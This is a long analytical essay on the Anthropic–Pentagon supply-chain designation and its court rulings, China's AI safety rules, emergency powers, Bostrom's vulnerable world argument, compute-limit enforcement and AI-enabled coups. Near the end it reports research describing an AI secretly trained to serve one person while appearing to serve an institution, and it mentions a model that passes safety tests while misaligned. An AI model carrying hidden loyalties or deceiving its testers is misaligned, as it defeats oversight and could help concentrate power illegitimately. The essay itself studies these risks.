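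That autumn the Pentagon asked for a new contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Amodei told officials that Claude was not reliable enough to decide whom to kill, and that Congress had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. He offered several times to help the department switch suppliers.

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage the government's systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.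 Using the Act would imply that the department needed Claude, which would conflict with labelling its supplier a security risk.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump posted that the company's selfishness was "putting AMERICAN LIVES at risk" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even activity unrelated to the military. Duffy points out in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that the United States and Israel began bombing Iran within hours, using Anthropic's tools.

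These posts fit Wæver's account closely. Two powerful speakers named a threat to soldiers' lives, and the first audience, the federal agencies, accepted it almost immediately. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude. The Treasury and the State Department soon stopped using it. Nobody had yet written down why Anthropic was a risk. The Pentagon's whole explanation was a four-page memo dated 2 March, three days after the posts. Its author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft of the contract.

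### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. It filed both challenges on 9 March.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, passed in 2010 | Section 4713, passed in 2018 |
| Who might pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
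| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology the government buys |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Whether the process was fair | No, Anthropic had no hearing beforehand | Yes, Anthropic had prompt notice and a chance to reply |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

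Lin found that the government had abandoned the main claim in Michael's memo, that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door during a war. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, the company cannot change it, switch it off or see what soldiers ask it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The only remaining concern specific to Anthropic was a lack of trust, which the Pentagon justified mostly by citing the company's public statements. Lin ruled that this was retaliation for speech, which the First Amendment forbids, and that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), she also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She left the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere.

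The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) was more concerned with what Anthropic does to Claude before delivery. The company trains the model to follow certain principles and refuse some tasks, and these restrictions had stopped government users more than once. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an over-constrained model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail. A dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

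Lin had looked at similar incidents and found them much less alarming. The one she described in detail involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the overseas case, an unnamed executive had questioned how the military was using Claude, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

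Both courts could be right about the technology. Anthropic can't interfere with a model after delivery, but its earlier training could still make the model refuse at a bad moment. The harder question is whether Congress meant to cover that danger. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the risk under the older law as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements", and an American company that openly negotiates its terms doesn't resemble any of these. The 2018 law is broader, since it covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier argues that the majority still read it too broadly, relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

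Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records her as saying that it did, but this must be a mistake, because that was the majority's view. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that she had already criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May. At the same hearing, Judge Neomi Rao, who joined Katsas, called the technology "a fundamental black box", a description that applies equally to the models the Pentagon buys from Anthropic's rivals.

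The war probably mattered too. In April the same three judges had refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained" financial loss to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI "during an active military conflict". An emergency clause in the 2018 law also lets an agency act before hearing from the company if national security requires urgent action. The Pentagon relied on this clause, even though it had used Claude under the same two limits for about two years and planned to keep using it for up to six more months.

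Every major lab trains its models to refuse some requests, so a broad reading of the law could expose every lab. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling widens the meaning of a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. A later court could limit the ruling to its facts. Still, the ruling comes close to what Patel feared, because an appeals court agreed with officials who treated the possibility that a model would refuse an order as a threat to national security.

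On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the decision puts companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. By 20 November the court had not said whether it would take the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects that it will, because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive branch, though three cases are not much to base a forecast on.

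Until then, the surviving designation keeps Claude out of Pentagon contracts, but its practical effect may be wider. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advise contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, though the law does not require this. By the spring, more than a hundred business customers had contacted the company, worried about being associated with it.

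The episode has also made it harder to trust later decisions. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites both the designation and the June export controls on Anthropic's models as signs of politicised government. Nobody has shown that the controls were a punishment, and a model that is unusually good at hacking is a plausible reason for them. But once officials have used one security power against a critic, people are likely to doubt their reasons for using another.

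### Who was defending democratic control

Both sides claimed to be defending democracy. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". According to Wiblin (2026), Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, made the same case at more length, asking whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. Even a ban on targeting civilians requires someone to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting. If the ban is in a supplier's contract, the supplier gets some say in those decisions.

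Michael gave an example that supports Luckey. He said Anthropic's leaders told him in a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Few people would want a general to have to call a software company during an attack. But according to Lin, the government had no evidence that Anthropic sought any control over operations beyond the usage terms.

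Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a narrower argument for the America First Policy Institute. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business. He objects when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over some lawful uses of its product, because commanders cannot be sure what the supplier will do. This is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it doesn't explain why Hegseth told contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

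Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, based his argument more on power than on democracy in his essay "Anthropic and Alignment". a16z republished an interview about the essay as *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Limits of Private Power*. Thompson reasoned that if Amodei is right to compare advances in AI to nuclear weapons, a frontier lab is building power that could rival the American military's, and no government would tolerate that. In his view, Anthropic could either accept a subservient position or expect the government to try to destroy it. He thought the company's concerns were legitimate but its position intolerable. He later said he had been describing what was happening, not saying whether it was good or bad.

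Robert Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, replied to both men in late March. He accepts that Thompson may be right about how powerful states behave, but says Thompson goes from predicting that behaviour to excusing it. He also doubts that fear of private power explains what the Pentagon did. A government with that fear would presumably have proposed laws for the whole industry. Instead, the Pentagon singled out the lab that had done most to warn the government, and signed a contract with OpenAI.

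Events since then have mostly supported Wiblin's view over Thompson's. The day after Wiblin recorded his reply, Lin issued the preliminary injunction that Wiblin had thought likely. Anthropic neither submitted nor collapsed, and its stock market debut went ahead in November. Wiblin also hoped that the case would set a precedent protecting the AI industry from this kind of pressure, but the most important precedent so far, from the D.C. Circuit, favours the Pentagon.

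Wiblin replies to Luckey that the phrase "believe in democracy" confuses two ideas. He doesn't dispute the first, that elected leaders should run the army. He objects to the second, that citizens and companies must do whatever those leaders ask, because he thinks the freedom to turn the government down without facing ruin is part of what makes a country democratic. He agrees that the Pentagon could reasonably have ended the contract, but adds that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome contractual limits on a less scrupulous successor.

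Wiblin also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which nearly twice as many Americans supported AI companies restricting military use as said the military should use the tools however it wants. This is useful evidence against Hegseth's claim to speak for the American people. But a poll does not confer a mandate, and most respondents had probably thought little about the subject. Wiblin would presumably not want Anthropic to drop its limits if public opinion changed.

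Wiblin was also answering a charge of hypocrisy from the investor Marc Andreessen, who had written that everyone who used to favour government control of AI now opposed it. Wiblin compares their position to supporting a law that lets a fire chief close streets for safety, then objecting when the chief closes them to collect bribes. The analogy works because the law states a purpose, and people can judge the chief by it. If the law let him close streets because of "risk", abuse would be much harder to prove.

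Neither side had a strong claim to be defending public control. The limits came from Anthropic's executives, who could drop them without asking anybody. An "all lawful uses" standard gives legislatures some control because they make laws, but the Pentagon writes some of the relevant rules itself. Its policy on autonomous weapons, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, is a directive that the department can rewrite. Congress could have settled both questions by statute but had not. Luckey is right that elected leaders should decide such things, but those leaders include members of Congress as well as the president.

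The Pentagon still has a better claim than Anthropic to decide how it fights. Its claim to punish the company is much weaker, because ending the contract would have been enough to protect the army from an unsuitable supplier. By the test for authoritarian drift, the designation is a step in the wrong direction. Unlike the Commerce Department's order on foreign access, it rested on a law whose original purpose is on record, so outsiders can see how far officials have moved from that purpose. The designation also made criticism riskier. Thirty-eight people working at major AI companies told Lin's court that such punishments would chill debate among those best placed to warn of misuse. Anthropic could still turn to the courts, which had the power to demand reasons and impose consequences, and one court used that power within three weeks of the lawsuit.

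### Political content as a safety risk in China

China's safety rules already cover political speech, so officials do not need to stretch the meaning of safety to include it. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so it can apply to a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice and to one that criticises the government.

China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the internet regulator and six other agencies brought into force in August 2023. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values". It forbids content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines social stability, as well as content that promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the regulator for any service that could influence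 public opinion or mobilise people.

The standards committee's 2024 requirements set tests for these duties. They list 31 risks in five groups, and a national standard that took effect in November 2025 kept the list. The first group covers breaches of core socialist values. The others include discrimination, theft of trade secrets, invasion of privacy, and answers too unreliable for uses such as medicine. The 2024 text requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse.

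A developer cannot pass the safety assessment by making its model avoid politics. The model must also refuse no more than 5% of a second sample of questions, which has to include some about China's political system, history and national heroes, so it has to give acceptable answers on these subjects. Engineers use the same procedure to check for help with violence and for insults to the nation, so a company that objected to the political questions would be objecting to part of its safety assessment.

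Chinese concern about more familiar AI risks appears genuine despite political control. A safety framework that the standards committee helped to publish in September 2025 covers loss of human control over AI and the spread of knowledge about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. But Chinese citizens have no independent court where they can argue that criticism is not a safety risk.

The American constitution makes rules like Article 4 very hard to impose on the public, but a government can also influence models through what it buys. In July 2025 Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Seven months later he called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" in a post. The order is far narrower than the Chinese measures because it covers only federal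 purchases. But officials would decide what counted as neutral, and their decisions could also affect the models the public uses, since developers may not want to train a separate model for the government.

### Whether emergency powers end with the emergency

The Covid-19 pandemic gives the best recent evidence of what governments do with emergency powers, because nearly all of them faced the same threat at the same time. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg that measures democracy, tracked the responses of 144 countries from March 2020. Its researchers looked for seven kinds of violation:

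- discriminatory measures
- suspension of rights that treaties say governments may never suspend
- abusive enforcement
- emergency measures with no time limit
- limits on the legislature
- official disinformation
- restrictions on the media

A lockdown did not by itself count as a violation. A government that closed every restaurant in the country could still score well if the closure was proportionate, temporary and open to challenge.

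V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2021* found major violations of democratic standards during the pandemic in 9 democracies and moderate ones in another 23. Fifty-five autocracies had major or moderate violations, and the remaining 57 countries had minor violations or none. About a third of all countries had emergency measures without a time limit. Restrictions on the media were the most common violation, so critics were often among the first people affected by the new powers. In China, Zhang Zhan, a former lawyer who had posted videos from Wuhan early in the outbreak, received four years in prison for "picking quarrels and provoking trouble".

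Amanda Edgell and colleagues, who built the index, found no clear sign in 2021 that countries with more violations had fewer deaths. That undermines the claim that governments had to break democratic standards to save lives, but the comparison is rough because some autocracies hid deaths and countries differed in population age, wealth and luck. The index also relies on researchers' judgement of what is proportionate.

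Several democracies used strong measures without doing lasting damage. New Zealand imposed one of the world's strictest lockdowns, but its parliament set up a committee, chaired by the leader of the opposition, to question ministers. The state of emergency ended after seven weeks. Finland used its Emergency Powers Act for three months in 2020 under parliamentary review, then gave the powers up. Taiwan relied on its existing disease control law and did not declare a state of emergency. All three had advantages that other countries lacked, including trusted governments and, for New Zealand and Taiwan, island borders.

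In March 2020, Hungary's parliament let Viktor Orbán's government rule by decree with no end date, and made it a crime to spread false information that hindered the pandemic response. The government gave up the open-ended decree powers in June but declared a new emergency that autumn. In May 2022, as the pandemic faded, it replaced that emergency with one based on the war in Ukraine, which allowed it to keep ruling by decree. Parliament then extended the new emergency repeatedly.

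V-Dem's pandemic data cover how governments behaved during the crisis, so they can't prove that the powers lasted. A 2021 study by Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney comes closer to answering that question. They examined 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. If the risk in a normal year were 4%, for example, it would rise to 7% in an emergency year. This doesn't prove that emergencies cause the decline. A war or a coup attempt can both damage democracy and prompt an emergency, and a leader who already plans to weaken parliament has a reason to declare one.

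Even in a stable democracy, a government can keep using an emergency power after the original reason for it has passed, or find a new purpose for it. In March 2020 American officials used a public health law to expel migrants at the border without the usual chance to claim asylum. The expulsions continued until May 2023, long after pandemic restrictions had ended for most Americans, and by then many politicians openly defended them as border control. President Carter declared a national emergency over the hostage crisis in Iran in November 1979. The hostages came home in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency, mainly to keep sanctions in place.

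An emergency over AI could be even harder to end. Officials could see Covid deaths fall, and the hostages' return was an obvious time to end that emergency. With AI, each new frontier model could bring a new danger, and a year without a disaster could mean either that the powers had worked or that they were unnecessary.

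## Surveillance and concentrated power as results of restricting AI

A government that limits who may build or use AI needs surveillance to find out who is breaking the limit. It also has to exempt somebody, usually a few labs and its own agencies, which then hold capabilities that nobody else has. Both effects could follow even from a clearly written law that honest officials apply to a real danger.

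### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known argument that safety might require mass surveillance comes from Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are technologies that do some harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, but people cannot uninvent a technology once they have discovered it.

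Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball. Building one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Governments might have closed physics departments and confiscated glass, but the secret would have leaked. Sooner or later people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom or to see what would happen.

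His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today), or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

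- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99% of people strongly oppose what they are doing.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

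Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability. The last column of the table applies them to AI, though only the race is his own example.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | A possible AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | A freely available model guides a novice through making a pathogen |
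| 2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating | Nuclear states that can each win by striking first | Labs launch unsafe systems for fear of losing a race |
| 2b | Many people gain from small harms that add up to a disaster | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Millions of firms hand decisions to AI until people cannot take them back |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and even well-coordinated people go ahead | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | A model passes every safety test but is misaligned |

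Watching individuals helps mainly against type 1 risks, where a technology lets small groups kill on a huge scale. A race between labs or states calls for agreements that they cannot easily break, and Bostrom thinks stronger domestic surveillance might make conflict between states worse. Anyone who wants to monitor the public for AI safety therefore has to show that AI could give small groups this ability. Evidence that labs are racing recklessly doesn't support such monitoring.

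Bostrom thinks that protecting against a type 1 vulnerability would require states to intercept anybody who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones round their neck. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and sends anything suspicious to a "patriot monitoring station", where an official can question the wearer or send police or a drone. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and both AI and people watch the officials for abuse. Bostrom calculated that monitoring everyone on Earth would take less than 1% of world GDP if the system cost $140 per person each year.

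He does not recommend building the system. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His argument gives one reason for more surveillance and stronger global governance, which readers would need to weigh against opposing reasons that he mostly leaves aside. He does mention that despots could use the system to prevent rebellion, an intolerant majority could use it against people who live differently, and a captured world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

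Bostrom writes that if a single attacker could start a pandemic that killed billions, a country that refused to monitor its citizens because of a constitutional right to privacy would be a "delinquent member of the international community". He also thinks the world could not wait for such a threat to appear before building a surveillance system, because that would take years and a blogger could spread a dangerous discovery in hours. He therefore considers building the system early and leaving it mostly unused.

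### Objections to watching everyone

Very few people want to destroy civilisation, and some who wanted to kill large numbers of people lacked the competence to do it. In 1993 Aum Shinrikyo, a well-funded Japanese cult with its own laboratories, sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo and apparently infected nobody, because it had grown a harmless vaccine strain.

Bostrom replies that even one person in a million would be too many, since that is 8,000 people worldwide. Halving their number would reduce the risk only modestly. Suppose the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation is between 1 and 10,000, and is as likely to fall between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, and so on for each tenfold range. Eight thousand attackers would then have about a 98% chance of being enough, and 4,000 would have a 90% chance. This calculation assumes that all of them can use the technology. Aum's failure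 suggests that most could not, but an AI model that supplied the missing expertise would remove much of that protection.

The number of would-be attackers may also depend on how a government treats people. *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković's reply to Bostrom, argues that totalitarian rule creates people who want a catastrophe. Ćirković names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is thin evidence, but if Ćirković is right, a harsh surveillance state built to catch attackers would also create some.

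Plotters this rare are also hard to identify. A monitoring system that correctly classified 99.9% of plotters and 99.9% of everyone else would catch nearly all of the 8,000, but it would also flag about 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for each plotter. Bostrom thinks that after the ruin of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even that ratio would require a system that wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000.

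Human reviewers could clear most of the innocent if they took enough care, but they may not. According to investigative reports cited in *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), Israeli analysts spent about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system called Lavender had identified as a target in Gaza, checking only that the person was male. The Israeli military says its analysts verify that targets meet the criteria of international law.

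Surveillance also creates a catastrophic risk of its own. Bostrom concedes that even an unused system would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for anyone who seized it. He answers that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. A rough comparison shows how much that answer has to bear. Let *v* be the probability that a type 1 vulnerability appears, *e* the share of the resulting disasters that surveillance would prevent, and *t* the probability that surveillance leads to a lasting tyranny about as bad as such a disaster. Surveillance lowers the total risk only if

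$$v\,e>t$$

If *v* is 10% and *e* is 50%, then *t* must be below 5%. Nobody knows these numbers, but we have much more historical evidence about tyrannies than about black balls.

Critics also point to milder measures. Bostrom himself suggests replacing privately owned DNA synthesis machines with a few closely monitored providers, and checking the backgrounds of people who work in some laboratories. Better vaccines and masks would protect people without surveillance. Bostrom's defenders reply that such measures would not stop a type 1 vulnerability, which he defines as one that makes devastation extremely likely in a world like ours. They are right about the definition, but it does not establish whether any real technology fits it.

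Ćirković would try to answer that in advance by mapping which technologies lead to which others, so that people could identify the black balls, the technologies that would destroy civilisation, and avoid developing them. But a map of the easiest ways to destroy civilisation would itself be dangerous. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) describes this problem in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, where he suggests that naming a "recipe for ruin" may be almost enough to bring it about. He thinks early warnings about AI inspired several power-seeking people to start what became leading AI companies.

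A narrower version of Bostrom's argument survives these objections. If one person could kill millions with things anybody can buy, and no defence worked, punishing attackers afterwards would not be enough. Nielsen takes that possibility seriously and asks whether surveillance could be "provably beneficial", with very strong guarantees that it would suppress catastrophic acts while protecting ordinary liberties. He is encouraged that past systems had so little outside oversight, because this means designers have hardly tried to do better. He has no design yet, and is "extremely uneasy" about power passing to the people who build technology.

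### Enforcing a limit on training

Training a frontier model takes a great deal of equipment, so AI does not yet resemble glass and batteries. California's 2025 law on frontier models applies to those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In practice, an Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would occupy about 32,000 chips for 90 days. At $2 an hour for each chip, it would cost about $140 million.

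Few organisations can pay for a data centre big enough for large training runs, which uses as much electricity as a town. A regulator could require the owner to report these runs and identify any customer who rents thousands of chips. In 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Such reporting involves a few dozen companies at most and does not require monitoring the public.

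It gets harder because developers keep finding ways to do the same thing with less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. If a capability needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today, the time until it needs only 10<sup>24</sup> is

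$$t=\frac{\ln(10^{26}/10^{24})}{\ln 6}=\frac{\ln 100}{\ln 6}\approx 2.6\text{ years}$$

With the same chips and rents as before, the requirement would fall like this:

| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips for a 90-day run | Cost of renting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 32,000 | $140 million |
| 2.6 | 10<sup>24</sup> | 320 | $1.4 million |
| 5.1 | 10<sup>22</sup> | 3 | $14,000 |

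After 2.6 years, thousands of companies and universities could afford the run, and after five, so could many individuals. Inspection would also become much more intrusive. If the world had a million suitable chips, an inspector checking them at random would need to check about 92 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one used in a forbidden run on 32,000 chips. That number would rise to about 9,300 for a run on 320 chips, and to about 630,000, most of the world's chips, for a run on three.

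The last row of the table is much less certain than the second. An earlier estimate by some of the same researchers put the total gain at 22,000-fold over ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold fall would take 4.6 years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) shows that efficiency gains depend heavily on scale. For tiny models trained with 10<sup>16</sup> operations, the gain over a decade may have been only about 20-fold. A rate measured on large models may therefore overstate how soon a capability will reach a home computer. But better chips would bring the date forward, and so would training a small model on a stronger model's answers.

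A government could respond by lowering its threshold every year and watching more people. Or it could accept that a limit on training only delays the spread of a capability, and use the delay to repair software, stockpile masks and develop vaccines. The second policy requires much less surveillance, but it fails if no defence is ready in time.

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, thinks strictly enforcing limits on computing power would require monitoring people's home computers. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) notes that gaming computers use the same kind of chip as AI training, and that volunteers could pool their computers over the internet. It quotes the policy researcher Yonadav Shavit, who studied how to monitor chips and warned that exhaustive enforcement would mean policing citizens' personal computers, which he called "highly unacceptable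 on ethical grounds". Howard concludes that limits on computing power are pointless. That conclusion is too strong, because slow home internet connections make pooled training much less efficient than training in a single data centre. A limit that stopped the largest training runs but missed some small ones could still provide extra time.

Limits on use lead to a different kind of monitoring. Labs that offer their models online can scan customers' requests for signs of an attack, and the major labs do. Some restrictions also depend on who the customer is. When the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, the company could not have determined exactly which users to cut off without checking every user's nationality. Rules like this can require identity checks on millions of people, even if the government does not inspect any chips.

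### Inspection that reveals less

Shavit's own proposal would let inspectors check whether a training run broke the rules without seeing the developer's secrets or taking away the model or its data. Each chip would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if the weights change but does not reveal them. The developer would keep a record of how it trained the model. Inspectors would take fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the developer would show that these matched the record by repeating small parts of the training in a facility both sides trusted.

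Arms control offers a precedent. In the late 1990s, American, Russian and international experts developed equipment that used a red or green light to show whether a sealed container held weapons-grade plutonium. The inspector saw nothing else, so the owner's bomb design stayed secret.

Bostrom suggests a similar principle, which he calls structured transparency, for surveillance in general. Several independent bodies would have to agree before the system could operate, and each official would receive only the information needed for a particular decision. In *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, Barez, Friend and colleagues propose tools including an audit log that attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each decision. Such a proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, so a court could confirm that an agency had followed its rules without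 reading everyone's messages. The paper cautions that encryption cannot stop a government from requiring cameras.

The same caution applies to monitoring chips. Recording fingerprints of AI training on 32,000 chips in a data centre reveals very little about anyone's private life. If every laptop recorded them, officials would have a list of who was training models at home, and a later government could ask for more than fingerprints. Legislators should therefore write the purpose of the monitoring into law from the start and limit the size of machine it covers.

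Even good designs can fail if nobody enforces them. Barez and colleagues found that democracies often exempt surveillance from their usual checks when officials cite security. In one of their examples, Dutch legislators learned about SyRI, a secret system that scored people's risk of welfare fraud, only after leaks. The checks eventually worked in this case, when a Dutch court stopped the system in 2020 for violating human rights.

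In a study published in June 2026, Sania and colleagues examined six systems to test whether dividing a surveillance system among many owners prevents abuse by keeping any single official from controlling it. The most centralised of the six were a police platform in Xinjiang that collects data on Uyghurs, and Sfera, a facial recognition system in the Moscow metro. Moscow introduced Sfera as a convenient way to pay fares, but by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people over protests. Russia's law on biometric data exempts security and police work, so few institutions could object.

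Flock Safety, an American company whose cameras read number plates in more than 6,000 cities, had the most fragmented system. Its customers, which include police forces, businesses and homeowners' associations, own the footage they collect. Sania and colleagues found that this system also escaped oversight, because nobody was clearly responsible for the whole network. Federal agencies could get round state privacy laws through informal sharing with local users. Police had to record a reason for each search, but the reasons were often too vague for an auditor to check. The company had no reliable way to detect abuse by its users, and no single decision could shut the network down.

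The comparison has limits. Sania and colleagues chose six well-documented systems, only one of them highly fragmented, and looked for features that enable abuse before looking for features that prevent it. They also mention one success, in which Amsterdam abandoned SlimmeCheck, a welfare fraud detection system, after audits found it was biased. But Flock Safety alone shows that dividing control does not guarantee accountability. If hundreds of cloud companies each monitored their own customers for forbidden training and shared what they found with police, AI enforcement could develop the same problem.

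### Who keeps the strongest models

A law that keeps a dangerous AI model from the public usually lets the lab that built it keep using it, and gives some government agencies access. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), companies that use advanced systems internally may acquire abilities once associated with states, including sophisticated intelligence analysis and cyberweapons, without the democratic checks that states face.

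How much this matters depends partly on how long a lead lasts. In late 2025 the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another on Ho and colleagues' scale, and the frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year. That put the labs about four months apart, too little for one to dominate the rest. This could change if AI speeds up its own development. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that when growth accelerates, a small initial lead becomes proportionally larger, even if everyone follows the same path. Suppose a lab's capability doubles in one year, again in the next six months, and again in the three months after that. By then, a rival that started a year later will not have doubled once. The leader will be more than four times as capable as the rival, up from twice as capable when the rival started.

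The debate about internal models became more urgent in November 2026, when Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Six days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

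Holding back a model that could help thousands of people hack hospitals is probably right, but the lab can still benefit by using it to write code and plan strategy, while rivals, critics and most officials have never seen it. A two-week delay reduces that advantage only slightly. Outsiders also lose their best evidence of which lab is ahead, because they can't test an unreleased model. The White House's secret reviews may not solve this, because they cover models that are about to be released, and a company might never release its strongest one.

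Unreleased models can also do harm. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face involved models it had not released. A company that kept its best systems to itself would still need outside inspection, perhaps more than one that sold them, because it would have no customers to notice when something went wrong.

### Coups without soldiers

The most extreme danger of exclusive access is that someone uses it to seize a country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, researchers at Forethought, make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A person who wants to take power illegally has always needed help from soldiers, officials and engineers, many of whom may refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove the need to persuade them.

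Soldiers' unwillingness to follow orders has helped stop coups before. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and, as Bostrom notes, held all three of the country's nuclear briefcases. Their coup collapsed within days, partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, some of the soldiers he sent to the National Assembly held back, and legislators voted the decree down within hours.

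Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. Leaders could replace people who might disobey with AI systems that are loyal to them. Someone could secretly train a system to serve one person while it appeared to serve an institution, and the system might pass this loyalty on to any successors it helped to build. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is superhuman at planning, hacking or designing weapons. They might include a company's executives, military officers or an elected leader who wants to stay in power.

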